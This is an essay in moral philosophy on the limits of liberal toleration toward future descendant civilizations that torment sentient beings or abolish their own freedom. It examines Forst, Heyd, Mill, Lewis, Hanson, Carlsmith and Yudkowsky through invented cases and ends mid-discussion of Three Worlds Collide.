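# The limits of liberal toleration toward descendants who abandon tolerance or inflict suffering

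## What does it mean to tolerate a descendant civilization?

Liberal toleration is the practice of leaving other people free to hold beliefs and lead lives that one considers wrong. Its best-known early defences date from the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation in Europe, and mostly concerned people who had to share a country, such as Catholics and Protestants. Philosophers later applied the idea to sexual conduct, speech and whole cultures. It can also be extended to descendants, meaning whoever inherits our civilization, whether biological humans, altered humans, emulated minds (software that reproduces the workings of a brain) or artificial minds. The question is how far the living should respect values that they would reject but their descendants may come to hold.

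Many people's first answer is that a descendant civilization should run its own affairs. On this view, it has a claim to self-determination, the power of a group to choose and later revise its own values and institutions. The essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* describes a hypothetical case in which people in the nineteenth century gained the power to fix our values. They might have fixed gender roles, colonial hierarchies and attitudes to animals that many people now find abhorrent. Anyone glad that this didn't happen has some reason to give our descendants the same freedom.

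The claim faces three problems. A civilization may torment beings within it. It may use its freedom to choose values that end that freedom. And respect for its choices may depend on a belief in autonomy that descendants can abandon. Autonomy here means a person's capacity and opportunity to form, question and change their own goals.

### The parts of toleration

Rainer Forst's *Toleration*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides toleration into three components. Suppose a vegetarian shares a flat with a man who eats meat. She thinks eating meat is wrong, which is the objection component. Without it, she would be indifferent to his dinners or in favour of them, and neither attitude is toleration. She also thinks that what an adult cooks is his own decision, which gives her a reason not to interfere even though she still objects. This is the acceptance component. If he began to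 starve a dog in the kitchen, she would step in, because her reasons against that are stronger than her reasons for leaving him alone. This is the rejection component, and it marks the point past which holding back is wrong.

Toleration requires an objection that meets a minimum standard. Forst takes the case of a racist who restrains himself from acting on his contempt. If that restraint were a virtue, he would become more virtuous as his contempt grew. He should instead give up the contempt. Some objections to descendants are likely to fail the same standard. A person who recoils from a civilization only because its members have altered bodies has no objection that calls for toleration.

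Toleration must also be voluntary, since putting up with something one is powerless to change is only endurance. On Forst's account, a minority too weak to suppress others can still be tolerant if it would hold back even with the power to do so. For relations with descendants, it is more useful to define toleration more strictly, as deliberately not interfering with something that one objects to and could hinder. People today cannot ban a practice in the year 3000, but they can write constitutions, design schools and build technologies to try to make it less likely, so their restraint can be a real choice.

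Forst calls toleration "normatively dependent" because the reasons for objecting to a practice, for accepting it anyway and for rejecting it must all come from outside the concept. Toleration is good only when those reasons are good. Someone who judges a practice intolerable must still decide whether to respond with argument, a refusal to help or force.

### Why cruelty is not a candidate

The philosopher David Heyd (1996), in his edited collection *Toleration*, limits toleration to a fairly narrow range of conduct that one can justifiably disapprove of and should still leave alone. This excludes things that nobody should object to in the first place, such as another person's race, and things that nobody should tolerate, such as cruelty and murder. Heyd considers anti-Turkish incitement by German skinheads. An official who lets it pass may be afraid, or may need a compromise, but on Heyd's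 account she is not being tolerant, because the incitement is patently immoral. *Toleration a political or moral question* likewise treats murder and child abuse as matters for disapproval and the law, not toleration.

This boundary rests on a theory of what a tolerant person does. One can judge a belief or practice by whether it is true or good, ignoring who holds it, or one can consider whether the people who hold it chose freely and act with integrity. Heyd compares switching between these views to seeing a drawing as a rabbit and then as a duck, but never as both at once. He disagrees with Forst, whose essay *Between Domination and Justice* argues that the objection remains but the reasons for acceptance outweigh it. Heyd's tolerant person sets the objection aside, rather than weighing it against those reasons, because she is looking at the person. Heyd gives two cases in which she ought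 to look at the deed again: when the conduct is especially harmful, and when it is not genuinely the agent's own, as with the irresponsible behaviour of children.

Defining toleration does not settle what to do about a cruel civilization. If cruelty falls outside toleration, then leaving such a civilization alone is not toleration and needs other reasons. Fear of a war, or doubt that interference would work, could be good reasons. But if Heyd's account is right, leaving the victims to their fate cannot be defended as a way of respecting the people who torment them.

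Heyd's account also fits individuals better than civilizations. He argues that, in the strict sense, only human beings can show or receive toleration, and that governments can at best be neutral. If so, "tolerating a descendant civilization" is shorthand for restraint by some people toward others, and it stretches his concept further where the descendants are not human. Respecting an individual who acts with integrity means respecting one mind, but a civilization has rulers, dissenters and children. It may also contain moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for its own sake whether or not they can take part in politics. Some of those living in the civilization may have had no say in what it does.

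### Approving the choice and approving what people chose

Heyd's two ways of looking correspond roughly to two ways of approving a civilization's values. Substantive endorsement means approving them for what they are, while procedural endorsement means approving them for how the civilization chose them, whatever they are. Suppose that descendants decide, after a century of open debate, to devote most of their wealth to prayer. Substantive endorsement depends on whether prayer is a good use of a life. Procedural endorsement depends on whether critics got a hearing, whether anybody rigged the debate, and whether the people could have decided otherwise. Values can merit one kind of endorsement without the other. For example, a dictator might instil excellent values by indoctrination.

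Procedural endorsement is a possible reason for toleration, but it is distinct from toleration itself. People can tolerate a neighbour out of prudence without approving of his values or how he came by them. Forst distinguishes two more generous attitudes, respect and esteem. Citizens who respect one another regard each other as moral and political equals despite deep disagreement about how to live. Those who esteem one another also find something ethically valuable in the beliefs they do not share, which is a small degree of substantive endorsement.

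The procedural standard appeals to people who expect their descendants to hold strange values, because it would let them approve of those descendants without agreeing with them. But it is harder to apply than it looks. Much of the change between generations may be value drift, which the economist Robin Hanson has written about. In value drift, a population's values shift over generations without anybody choosing the result, so there is no procedure to approve. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fair procedure, so it is debatable whether the standard can stay neutral between values.

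### A future that people want can still be bad

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an unrecoverable dystopia clearly shows how choice and value can diverge. *The Precipice* (2020), his book about risks to humanity's long-term potential, describes this risk as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The word "locked" is important because it means that nobody can change the prevailing values or institutions for a very long time.

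Ord sorts these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives examples. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, such as a society imagined by the writer Scott Alexander that has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement but complies because the others would kill a rebel, so an outsider who left the society alone would not be respecting anyone's wishes.

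A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. A post on the EA Forum illustrates this with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more work to digital copies of minds or to AI agents until no conscious being remains. The society might look brilliant from outside, and its members might insist that their lives were worth living. On the many theories that make consciousness necessary for wellbeing, nobody there would benefit. The scenario is a poor guide to toleration because, if nothing in that world is conscious, it is unclear whose wishes an outsider would be respecting.

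The same wiki has a better, tamer example, a permanent world in which everyone lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness, may have to call it a dystopia, because a world built entirely for positive experience would contain vastly more happiness. Yet the inhabitants of the first world could be content and have no complaint against anyone. So people who call a world a dystopia are comparing it with what might have been, and the comparison depends on their moral theory.

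It therefore helps to separate three questions that people often conflate: whether a future is good, whether we should help bring it about, and whether anyone may stop it. Our utilitarian can consistently call the comfortable world a great waste, refuse to spend anything on creating it, campaign for something better, and still hold that nobody may overrule the people who choose it. Conversely, others might be permitted to block a splendid future if the only way to reach it were to conquer its neighbours.

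Tolerating something means not stopping it, and doesn't require helping it. A donor who declines to pay for a church, for example, has not persecuted its members. Between generations, however, the line between stopping and not helping is hard to draw, because descendants begin with whatever their predecessors leave them. A generation that deliberately withholds a technology or an institution from its successors may be both declining to help them and stopping them from doing what it would have made possible.

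### How descendants differ from foreigners

The closest familiar model is a liberal country's attitude to an illiberal foreign one. But foreigners already exist, and they can protest, bargain and sign treaties. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people cannot advocate for their own interests through politics or markets. Ord similarly said in an interview with Andy Fitch that we can't ask future people their opinion or let them vote. He still thinks we can guess some of their interests, and is confident that they would want more done about climate change. He suggests ombudspersons, perhaps with seats in legislatures, to speak for them. Such guesses work for interests that almost anyone would share, but they help much less with values that, by hypothesis, differ from ours.

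Distant descendants cannot retaliate either. Forst describes a form of toleration in which groups of roughly equal power leave each other alone because fighting would do both too much harm, and he cites the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as an example. He warns that this toleration may fail once the balance of power changes. Distant generations never have such a balance, because the living have great power over how their descendants start out but none over what those descendants do with the inheritance centuries later. The living therefore lack the prudential reasons that restrain rival states, so their restraint toward descendants has to rest mostly on principle.

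The most important difference between tolerating a descendant civilization and tolerating a foreign country is probably that earlier generations help form their descendants' values, while a foreign country's values already exist when outsiders decide whether to tolerate them. Past institutions persist and constrain later ones. Barrett and Schmidt give the examples of the United States Constitution, which still shapes American decisions, and of former colonies that still struggle with institutions their colonizers installed. They also report a fear that surveillance and life extension could let dictators hold power for a very long time, or that a very powerful AI could lock in whatever goals it received at the start.

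In Heyd's view, toleration suits people who are neither so distant that we are indifferent to them nor so close that we want to mould them. Heyd explains in *Education to toleration* that parents and teachers do not tolerate the wrong beliefs of children in their care, because their task is to create the capacity for choice that toleration later respects. Descendants strain this idea of toleration because they are as remote as strangers yet as open to moulding as pupils. Unlike pupils, they can never answer the people who taught them.

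One old argument for toleration is weak under these conditions. A long Christian tradition held that only voluntary faith pleases God, so compulsion is useless, and Locke, on Heyd's summary, argued that compelling belief is counterproductive. Augustine defended voluntary faith in his early writings but, as Forst recounts, later came to think that force combined with the right teaching could bring people to accept the truth from within. His reply looks stronger when one generation designs the upbringing of the next than it does for adult heretics, because people may never resist values they have held since childhood. Restraint toward descendants therefore needs some other support. A leading candidate is the value of personal autonomy, which Heyd finds in John Stuart Mill, but descendants may not share it.

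Every generation raises the next, so it cannot avoid influencing its descendants. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* recommends acting like a gardener, who tends the soil and removes weeds without knowing exactly what will bloom, rather than an architect, who fixes the structure in advance. The contrast is useful, but the gardener's approach still requires the current generation to decide what to weed out.

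### Three invented civilizations

Actual descendants would probably present several difficulties at once. Three invented cases pull them apart.

In the harmless case, a civilization spends its resources on something we find pointless and hurts nobody. It might rake a continent's worth of sand into patterns. Or its members might live in the digital pods that *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* describes, each in a simulated world with an artificial romantic companion, free from hunger, loneliness and disease. Because we object to how they live but nobody is harmed, the case isolates the reason for not interfering. If that reason fails even here, toleration toward descendants has no application. If it succeeds, we still have to explain why the choice should carry so much weight, particularly if the inhabitants themselves attach no importance to having chosen.

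In the cruelty case, 10 billion contented citizens keep 1 million sentient beings in severe pain. The citizens' elections and debates may be faultless, so the case isolates the question of whether a society's right to self-determination covers how it treats beings who have no say in its decisions. Someone who thinks so many good lives outweigh the suffering, and so judges this future good overall, still has to say whether anyone may stop the cruelty.

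In the closure case, 95% of a population vote to ban elections, dissent and departure forever, but nobody is tortured. The other 5% lose their exit right, which is a member's effective freedom to leave a group and live under other rules. So does everyone born afterwards, including the majority's grandchildren. Because the case involves no cruelty, it isolates the question of whether the power to choose includes the power to end choosing. Someone who endorses values because of how people chose them can cite the overwhelming vote, but later generations make no such choice to endorse.

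## Why defer to descendants whose values we reject?

We have several reasons to leave descendants free to act on values we reject. Ancestors make moral mistakes, stopping change would take a frightening amount of power, designing other people's values looks like tyranny, and what people do with their own resources is usually their own business. These reasons justify tolerating different things, and some of them give us no reason to tolerate a civilization that is cruel or abolishes its own freedom.

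### Ancestors would have fixed their mistakes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give a superintelligent AI if they learned to build one safely. Other people had proposed short lists of moral principles, and he complained that none of them had asked what would happen if the list was wrong. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. He thought morality had improved greatly over a few thousand years, and Americans still living could remember segregated buses, so some ordinary practice of 2004 might later look like a crime. His candidates included caging chimpanzees and sending children to school.

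As an argument for deference, this becomes:

1. Earlier generations held some gravely mistaken values and could not tell which ones they were.
2. If they had been able to fix their values for good, they would have fixed the mistakes as well.
3. We have no good reason to think that we are the first generation without such mistakes.

Therefore we should not fix our own values for good, and should leave our descendants able to correct them.

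The conclusion supports keeping correction possible. It doesn't show that whatever descendants come to value is right, or even likely to be an improvement. Yudkowsky himself distinguished what people decide from what he called their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly believing that the diamond is in it when it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", rather than on whatever people happen to decide. Actual descendants may be nothing like these improved people.

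The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that our gladness that people in the nineteenth century could not fix our values does little to support deferring to our descendants. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that produced them did not produce somebody with different values instead. If we blundered into creating a future full of beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

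Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the ancestors would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made us more like themselves. He imagines Aristotle being persuaded that slavery is wrong. If Aristotle had prevented abolition, he would then have made a mistake by his own standards. In another essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith attributes a similar thought to Yudkowsky, who did not want AI programmers to resemble ancient Greeks imposing on the future values they would drop if they understood more.

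The fallibility argument is strongest where descendants have learned something, but learning may be hard to recognize in advance. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most would recoil from interracial marriage. He is sure that even a very good future would contain something to horrify us, so he questions whether the past should have a veto.

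This makes our horror weaker evidence against our descendants' values than it feels, but still evidence. We'd be horrified by some improvements and by most disasters, and the argument gives us no reason to treat the two alike. Someone who expects three of the ten rights she believes in to be wrong can still be much surer of some than of others. She might doubt whether the right to private property will last but have almost no doubt that torturing people for fun is wrong.

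### Stopping drift would take a controlling power

Hanson doubts that learning explains much of the history of values. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases conversations in which Hanson argues that cultures spread when they grow and other cultures copy them, that most people go along with the world around them, and that argument seldom changes what they care about. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an average ancient Greek, after a temporary shock, would see a lot of good in our world and come to share most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that the Greek might still mind that we have stopped worshipping his gods and respecting family lineages, that we talk back to our elders, and that we care more about romance than about devotion to family. This dispute is hard to settle because we can't ask the ancient Greeks.

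Hanson had given the political side of his view in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He observed that human power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. If people live at least as long as before, they see more change in a lifetime, and older people have more reason to dislike the values of the younger and more powerful people they live alongside. Hanson thought it mattered little whether these younger people were machines or flesh.

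Hanson read Muehlhauser and Salamon as wanting the world to slow down until somebody could build AI with stable and desirable goals. He compared this with political totalitarianism, in which a central power prevents unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail. He coined "value totalitarians" for central powers that try to prevent unwanted changes in values through "thorough and detailed control of everything value-related". Such powers would give up growth until they felt sure of that control. They would also need either every team of AI developers to agree on the right values or the first successful team to stop all the others.

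Hanson's label, "value totalitarianism", is harsher than his conclusion. He doubted that the plan was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power needed even to attempt it, but he conceded that it "deserves to be among the range of responses considered". The person who reposted his comment online was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject Hanson's description of them.

Hanson defends deference by arguing that values have always drifted and will keep drifting unless somebody stops them, which only a power with global reach could do. If such a power is more dangerous than the drift, he concludes, we should let the drift continue. Most of the disagreement is about whether the power is more dangerous, which depends on how bad the drift would be.

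Carlsmith grants Hanson that, without control, our descendants' values would drift until they built a world we would find worthless even after fully understanding it and thinking it over. If so, he replies, anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to want more control over it. He also finds Hanson's use of the Greeks odd. Hanson seems to think both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should copy their restraint, which sounds like a way to end up horrified by our own descendants.

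The reply gives a good reason for control, but other reasons can outweigh it. Carlsmith admits that trying to control the values of future people still makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks people working on AI should take that discomfort seriously. He adds that more control need not mean locking in today's opinions, since it can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection.

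Hanson also defends deference on grounds of fairness. The AI researcher Katja Grace asked him whether we should try to reduce the risk that descendants forget what we care about. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that this seemed neither feasible nor fair, because descendants should be able to choose what they become, as we do. This argument fits badly with his account of drift. If circumstances and competition between cultures change people's values, and argument seldom does, then descendants whom we leave alone will not have chosen their values either, but will have whichever values happened to spread.

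Hanson makes a related appeal in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 Quillette essay, where he argues that future AIs are literally our descendants because we are giving them parts of our culture such as laughter, friendship and law. He adds that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants even when they differ greatly from oneself. But what natural selection favours doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment also pointed out that calling a computer virus our descendant wouldn't oblige us to treat it as we treat our children.

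The main remaining reason to defer is the danger of concentrated power. That danger is serious whatever the power is for, but it grows with the amount of power a project needs. Yudkowsky noted that it takes less influence to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into such a range. A prohibition on torture would need some enforcement, but probably much less than a programme to make everyone for the next thousand years love the right things.

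### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, thought that even well-meaning control over descendants would be a kind of domination. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. For instance, the owners of aeroplanes can decide who flies, and other people can be bombed from the air. He included in this the power of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics, prenatal conditioning and an education based on perfect psychology, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. Even if they had wonderful machines, their predecessors would already have decided what they would do with them.

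Lewis called the small group who would hold this power the conditioners. Teachers had always tried to mould children, usually with poor results, and he was grateful for their failures, but he expected the conditioners to succeed. He used the Chinese word *Tao* for a traditional morality that he believed was objectively valid and broadly shared across civilizations. Earlier teachers accepted that the Tao applied to them as well as to their pupils, and Lewis compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. But the conditioners would regard conscience as something they could manufacture, so they could not use their own consciences to decide which kind to make. As Lewis put it, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He thought they would act on whatever impulses they happened to have.

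His reasoning comes down to this:

1. A generation that can design its descendants' values rules over them.
2. Ruling over people is tyranny unless rulers and ruled answer to a standard that neither of them invented.
3. People who treat all values as possible products of design recognize no such standard.

Therefore people with that outlook would be tyrants if they designed their descendants' values.

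This gives descendants much less freedom than it first appears to. Lewis objected to conditioners, but he also did not think that people were entitled to abandon the Tao on their own. He accepted that morality could develop, but only from within, as a great poet changes a language he loves. He called an open mind about the ultimate foundations of morality "idiocy". A descendant civilization that gave up justice would presumably have appalled him, even if no conditioner was involved.

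Carlsmith's essay on Lewis considers the argument with and without moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is true and the conditioners don't believe it, they may make their descendants cruel or hollow. Even if they happen to instil the right values, they will see themselves as imposing their own preferences, when they could have been helping others see something true. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously. He also thinks realists can more easily explain what authority a teacher has over a pupil. But even if realism is true, having the true values would not entitle anyone to force them into other people's brains.

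If realism is false, Lewis's argument condemns parents as well as the conditioners. Carlsmith takes up Lewis's example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Without the Tao, any lesson the father chooses reflects his own will, so by Lewis's standard he is a small tyrant, and so is every other parent. He can't avoid this by deferring to what his son really values, because a young child has few settled values. Carlsmith concludes that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad.

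One of Lewis's mistakes, on this account, is to confuse affecting who will exist with changing the values of someone who already does. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants to maximize the number of paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. This differs from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain, because Alice never existed and so had no wishes for you to override.

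Lewis also seems to treat freedom as a fixed stock, so that whatever freedom one generation uses, its successors lose. In a variant of the example, you create Bob because you know he will be given a powerful machine and will use it to make joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes, nobody is forcing him, and he could make paperclips if he wanted to. His motives have causes, but they would have had causes even if nobody had planned him. Carlsmith relies here on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even though earlier events explain their choices.

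A designed person can be free, but that does not mean designers may do as they like. Carlsmith himself gives a good counterexample, in which a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. No copy has been brainwashed out of earlier values, and each is pleased to exist, yet this still looks like tyranny over the future. Carlsmith also concedes that it is hard to build a consistent ethics on the difference between creating people and changing them.

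Carlsmith thinks that when we influence people who already exist, it matters whether they consent, understand what is happening and can refuse, and how the influence works. Presenting someone with an argument is different from rewiring her neurons, even though both physically affect her brain. He doesn't think leaving future values to chance is always better than shaping them on purpose. Unguided nature cannot dominate anyone as a dictator can, but it produced smallpox and dementia. If he is right, Lewis has identified a danger in designing descendants but has not shown that every attempt to influence them is wrong.

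### The humans-who-like-paperclips

Respect for boundaries bears more directly on toleration, because it concerns what we may do about people whose values already differ from ours. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* is named after a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who share Clippy's strange taste for paperclips but don't kill anybody. This separates the taste from the killing, which most discussions of Clippy treat as a single problem.

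Carlsmith imagines a liberal society much like ours that includes a sect called the humans-who-like-paperclips. The sect appeared in the 1960s and has grown ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their backyards and garages, and the richer members own warehouses. Their neighbours include a woman who listens to noise music, a man who watches bad television while drunk, a stamp collector and a Mormon. Carlsmith asks why a liberal who leaves these neighbours alone should treat the paperclip enthusiasts any differently.

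Carlsmith's answer relies on boundaries around what is properly a person's own, such as her body, her property or her private life. Some of our preferences are about whether these boundaries work as they should. We want people to consent to their dealings with one another, for example, and we want a neighbour to stop stealing our paperclips. Other preferences, which he calls "meddling preferences", are about what another person does inside her own boundary, such as wanting the neighbour to stop collecting paperclips of her own. A theory that ranks whole worlds by how much happiness or beauty they contain will usually imply meddling preferences, because it counts what happens inside everyone's boundaries.

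The sect then becomes powerful. Its members are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than almost everyone else, and their work makes other people richer and healthier. All their transactions are voluntary and fully informed. Their numbers grow unusually fast, they own more and more of the capital, and they gain influence over politics and public opinion only by honest means. Analysts predict that within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined and enormous influence over humanity's future.

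Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclip makers go on respecting everyone's rights and that producing the paperclips involves no suffering or slavery. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard that is huge by today's standards. Still, most of the resources of the future become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks that losing distant galaxies to a sect that values paperclips would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but a very different kind of loss from a group killing everyone else and taking their property. Distant galaxies do not belong to us, so losing them is like losing a race to settle empty territory. An invader takes land where people already live, so we may defend ourselves by force. We may compete with the sect for unclaimed resources, but its taste for paperclips does not entitle us to attack it.

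The argument for deference is that people have a strong claim to use what is properly theirs as they wish, so long as they respect the boundaries of others. This claim holds even if somebody else would use the property better. If descendants acquire resources fairly and harm nobody, we may think them foolish and compete with them, but we may not coerce them.

Boundaries do not protect everything that happens inside them. Parents may not torture their children at home, and Carlsmith accepts that some human rights abuses justify crossing a national border. He expects the same problem to arise with digital minds, since people may one day be able to make them suffer on a home computer. In these cases, crossing a boundary is usually justified because someone inside it is violating someone else's boundaries. Carlsmith notes that when Yudkowsky wants to make intervention against aliens attractive,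 he writes about aliens who harm victims, as in *Three Worlds Collide*. By contrast, Carlsmith thinks that a human who woke up in an alien civilization that made paperclips and caused no suffering should mostly leave it alone, perhaps escaping to another planet.

Carlsmith grants that this ethic is not neutral between values. It also has to explain when something comes to belong to someone, which is especially difficult between generations. The sect bought its warehouses from willing sellers, but no similar purchase determines how much we owe our descendants. So the argument is stronger against overruling them than against spending resources on our own values first.

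Respecting boundaries will not guarantee a good future. Carlsmith points out that a world could obey basic liberal rules while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. He concludes that being nice to others is not enough, and that people who care about those things also need enough power to preserve them.

### What the arguments protect

The harmless case closely resembles the later stage of the paperclip story. If the sand-rakers acquired their continent fairly, their boundaries protect them even if we are quite certain that raking sand is pointless, and perhaps we shouldn't be so certain, given the fallibility argument. Hanson's warning counts against trying to ensure that no descendant ever takes up such a hobby, since that would require detailed control over a great many lives. Lewis's argument counts against engineers who would breed the taste out of people without any standard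 to answer to.

In the cruelty case, the boundary argument no longer supports leaving the civilization alone, because the million victims have boundaries too. The argument from our fallibility is also much weaker. We might hesitate if we were unsure whether the victims felt anything, but the case is defined so that they are in severe pain. And many of the past mistakes that make the argument persuasive, such as slavery, were failures to give enough weight to the victims, so they are a poor reason to ignore the victims here.

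Yudkowsky worried that an extrapolated majority might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out in the AI's starting design because he thought that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world. But he would have let the programmers abandon the project before it became irrevocable, or appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and refuse permission. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. These safeguards show that his deference to the majority had limits, although refusing to launch a machine is much easier than stopping a civilization of 10 billion people.

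Lewis's argument does not help the torturers either. He wanted to protect people from being made into whatever others pleased, and if the 10 billion breed or design their victims, they are the conditioners. Their contentment would not have reassured him, since he thought that conditioned people might be perfectly happy. Only Hanson's warning keeps much of its force here, because a power strong enough to police every descendant could be dangerous even if it began by rescuing victims. That is a reason to intervene carefully, but it gives the torturers no right to continue.

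In the closure case, most of these arguments count against the civilization. The fallibility argument is that ancestors should not fix their values while some of those values may be mistaken, and the 95% are doing exactly that. Yudkowsky was wary of irreversible steps for this reason, and wanted his AI's starting design to allow changes even to the rules for changing the rules. The voters also resemble Lewis's dominant generation. Carlsmith observes that even if a whole generation settled the values of the future by an inclusive and democratic process, the participants would be a tiny fraction of the people affected. The 95% may likewise be a very small minority of everyone who will have to live with the result.

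Hanson's warning applies both to the authorities, who need detailed control to prevent dissent permanently, and to outsiders, who might need a great deal of power to stop them. The boundary argument counts more clearly against the authorities, because the majority may give up their own votes but cannot consent on behalf of the 5% who want to leave.

It is harder to say whether the majority's grandchildren are free. Suppose they grow up loving the closed order and never want to leave. If Carlsmith is right about Bob, being raised to love it does not by itself make them unfree. But then the ban on leaving has no effect on them, and it restrains only those who came to want something else.

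## Does cruelty within a civilization end its claim to be left alone?

Respect for boundaries does not protect the torturers in the cruelty case, but they could still say that a civilization is entitled to govern itself. The best-known liberal limit on such claims is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he wrote. Friends may plead with a woman who is ruining her health, but they may not force her to stop for her own good.

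### From persons to groups

The simplest way to extend the harm principle to groups is to say that outsiders may coerce a group only to prevent harm to others. But "others" is ambiguous for a group in a way it isn't for an individual, because members of a group can harm each other. If the word means only people outside the group, a government that massacres its own subjects does no harm to others. If it means anyone who is not a willing party to what the group does, it also covers victims inside the group.

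The second reading is better. Mill's principle is persuasive for individuals because the person who makes a choice also bears most of its consequences. This is also true of a monastery where all the monks have agreed to fast, but not of a country where the majority forces a minority to fast.

Mill detested the polygamy of the Mormons in Utah, which he thought put half the community in chains, but he denied that any community had "a right to force another to be civilized". He opposed interference on the conditions that the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave, and that the sufferers had not asked outsiders for help. He also thought that Mormon women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs.

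The million victims in the cruelty case did not consent to their suffering. They may be unable to ask for help, but it would be perverse to treat the silence of a being that cannot speak as a wish to stay with its tormentors. Mill did not treat animals' silence that way. In *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, he wrote that the reasons for protecting children by law applied just as strongly to animals, and that anyone who called such laws meddling had misunderstood liberty.

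### Victims who had no say

The central argument against the 10 billion citizens is about whose choice their cruelty is:

1. Self-determination protects a group's choices about itself.
2. The million victims had no say in how the citizens treat them.
3. The victims are therefore not part of the "self" that chose, and the citizens were choosing for somebody else.

Therefore the citizens' claim to self-determination does not cover what they do to the victims.

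The second step needs revising, because every society makes decisions for infants, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born. If having no say were enough, no civilization would be entitled to vaccinate its babies. Having a say would not protect the victims either. If each of the million could vote, the citizens would still outnumber them 10,000 to 1, and losing the vote would not make their pain the majority's own business.

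People who vaccinate a baby are trying to help the baby, whereas the citizens keep the million in pain for some other purpose. So the second step should be that the victims did not accept their treatment and nobody chose it for their sake. The argument then covers outvoted minorities as well as animals, but still allows people to raise children.

The repaired argument also explains the limits that Carlsmith sets on parents and on the owners of digital minds. Someone who tortures a child in private, or a digital mind on a personal computer, is neither making a choice about his own life nor acting for the victim's good.

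Digital minds would be easier to abuse in secret. A child has teachers and neighbours who may notice bruises, while a mind on a laptop may have no contact with anybody except its owner, who might also be able to run many copies of it. Finding the abuse could require inspecting a great many private computers, which would be a serious drawback of enforcement.

The argument applies only to the cruelty. The 10 billion keep their claim to decide about their art, marriages and taxes, just as social workers who remove a child from violent parents do not gain the right to choose the parents' religion. Outsiders also need an acceptable way to stop the cruelty, since a rescue that killed the victims would be pointless. The argument does not settle whether so many contented lives could make this future good on balance, but even if they could, the citizens would not be entitled to hurt the million.

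### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, published online in 2009, humans try to apply this sort of argument to an alien species, and then a more advanced species applies it to them. Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

A human starship meets a crystalline species that the crew call the Babyeaters. According to the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one of them. The victims are more like preteens, so "babies" is a mistranslation. They can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults swallow them. The custom began when the tribes could not feed so many children. The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". Later they could have altered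 themselves to have only one child each, but they refused, because they consider the sacrifice the central truth of life.

In other respects the Babyeaters are hard to despise. They love the children they eat, and they have abolished war between their tribes. One of the human officers starts to say that the crew can't impose human standards on them, and a colleague slaps him. She asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The Babyeater children do not want to be eaten either, and they run from their parents when the time comes. The few who survive will grow up to approve of the custom, but they cannot accept it for those who were eaten.

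The ship's leader, Akon, later makes nearly the same argument. He says that the humans want to respect the Babyeaters' choices, but that the children, "who do not share that choice, are unwilling victims".

Akon is talking to a second, more advanced species, the Superhappies. They have eliminated suffering among themselves and feel the suffering of others through empathy. They are appalled that humans still let their children experience bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and they judge humanity much as the humans judge the Babyeaters.

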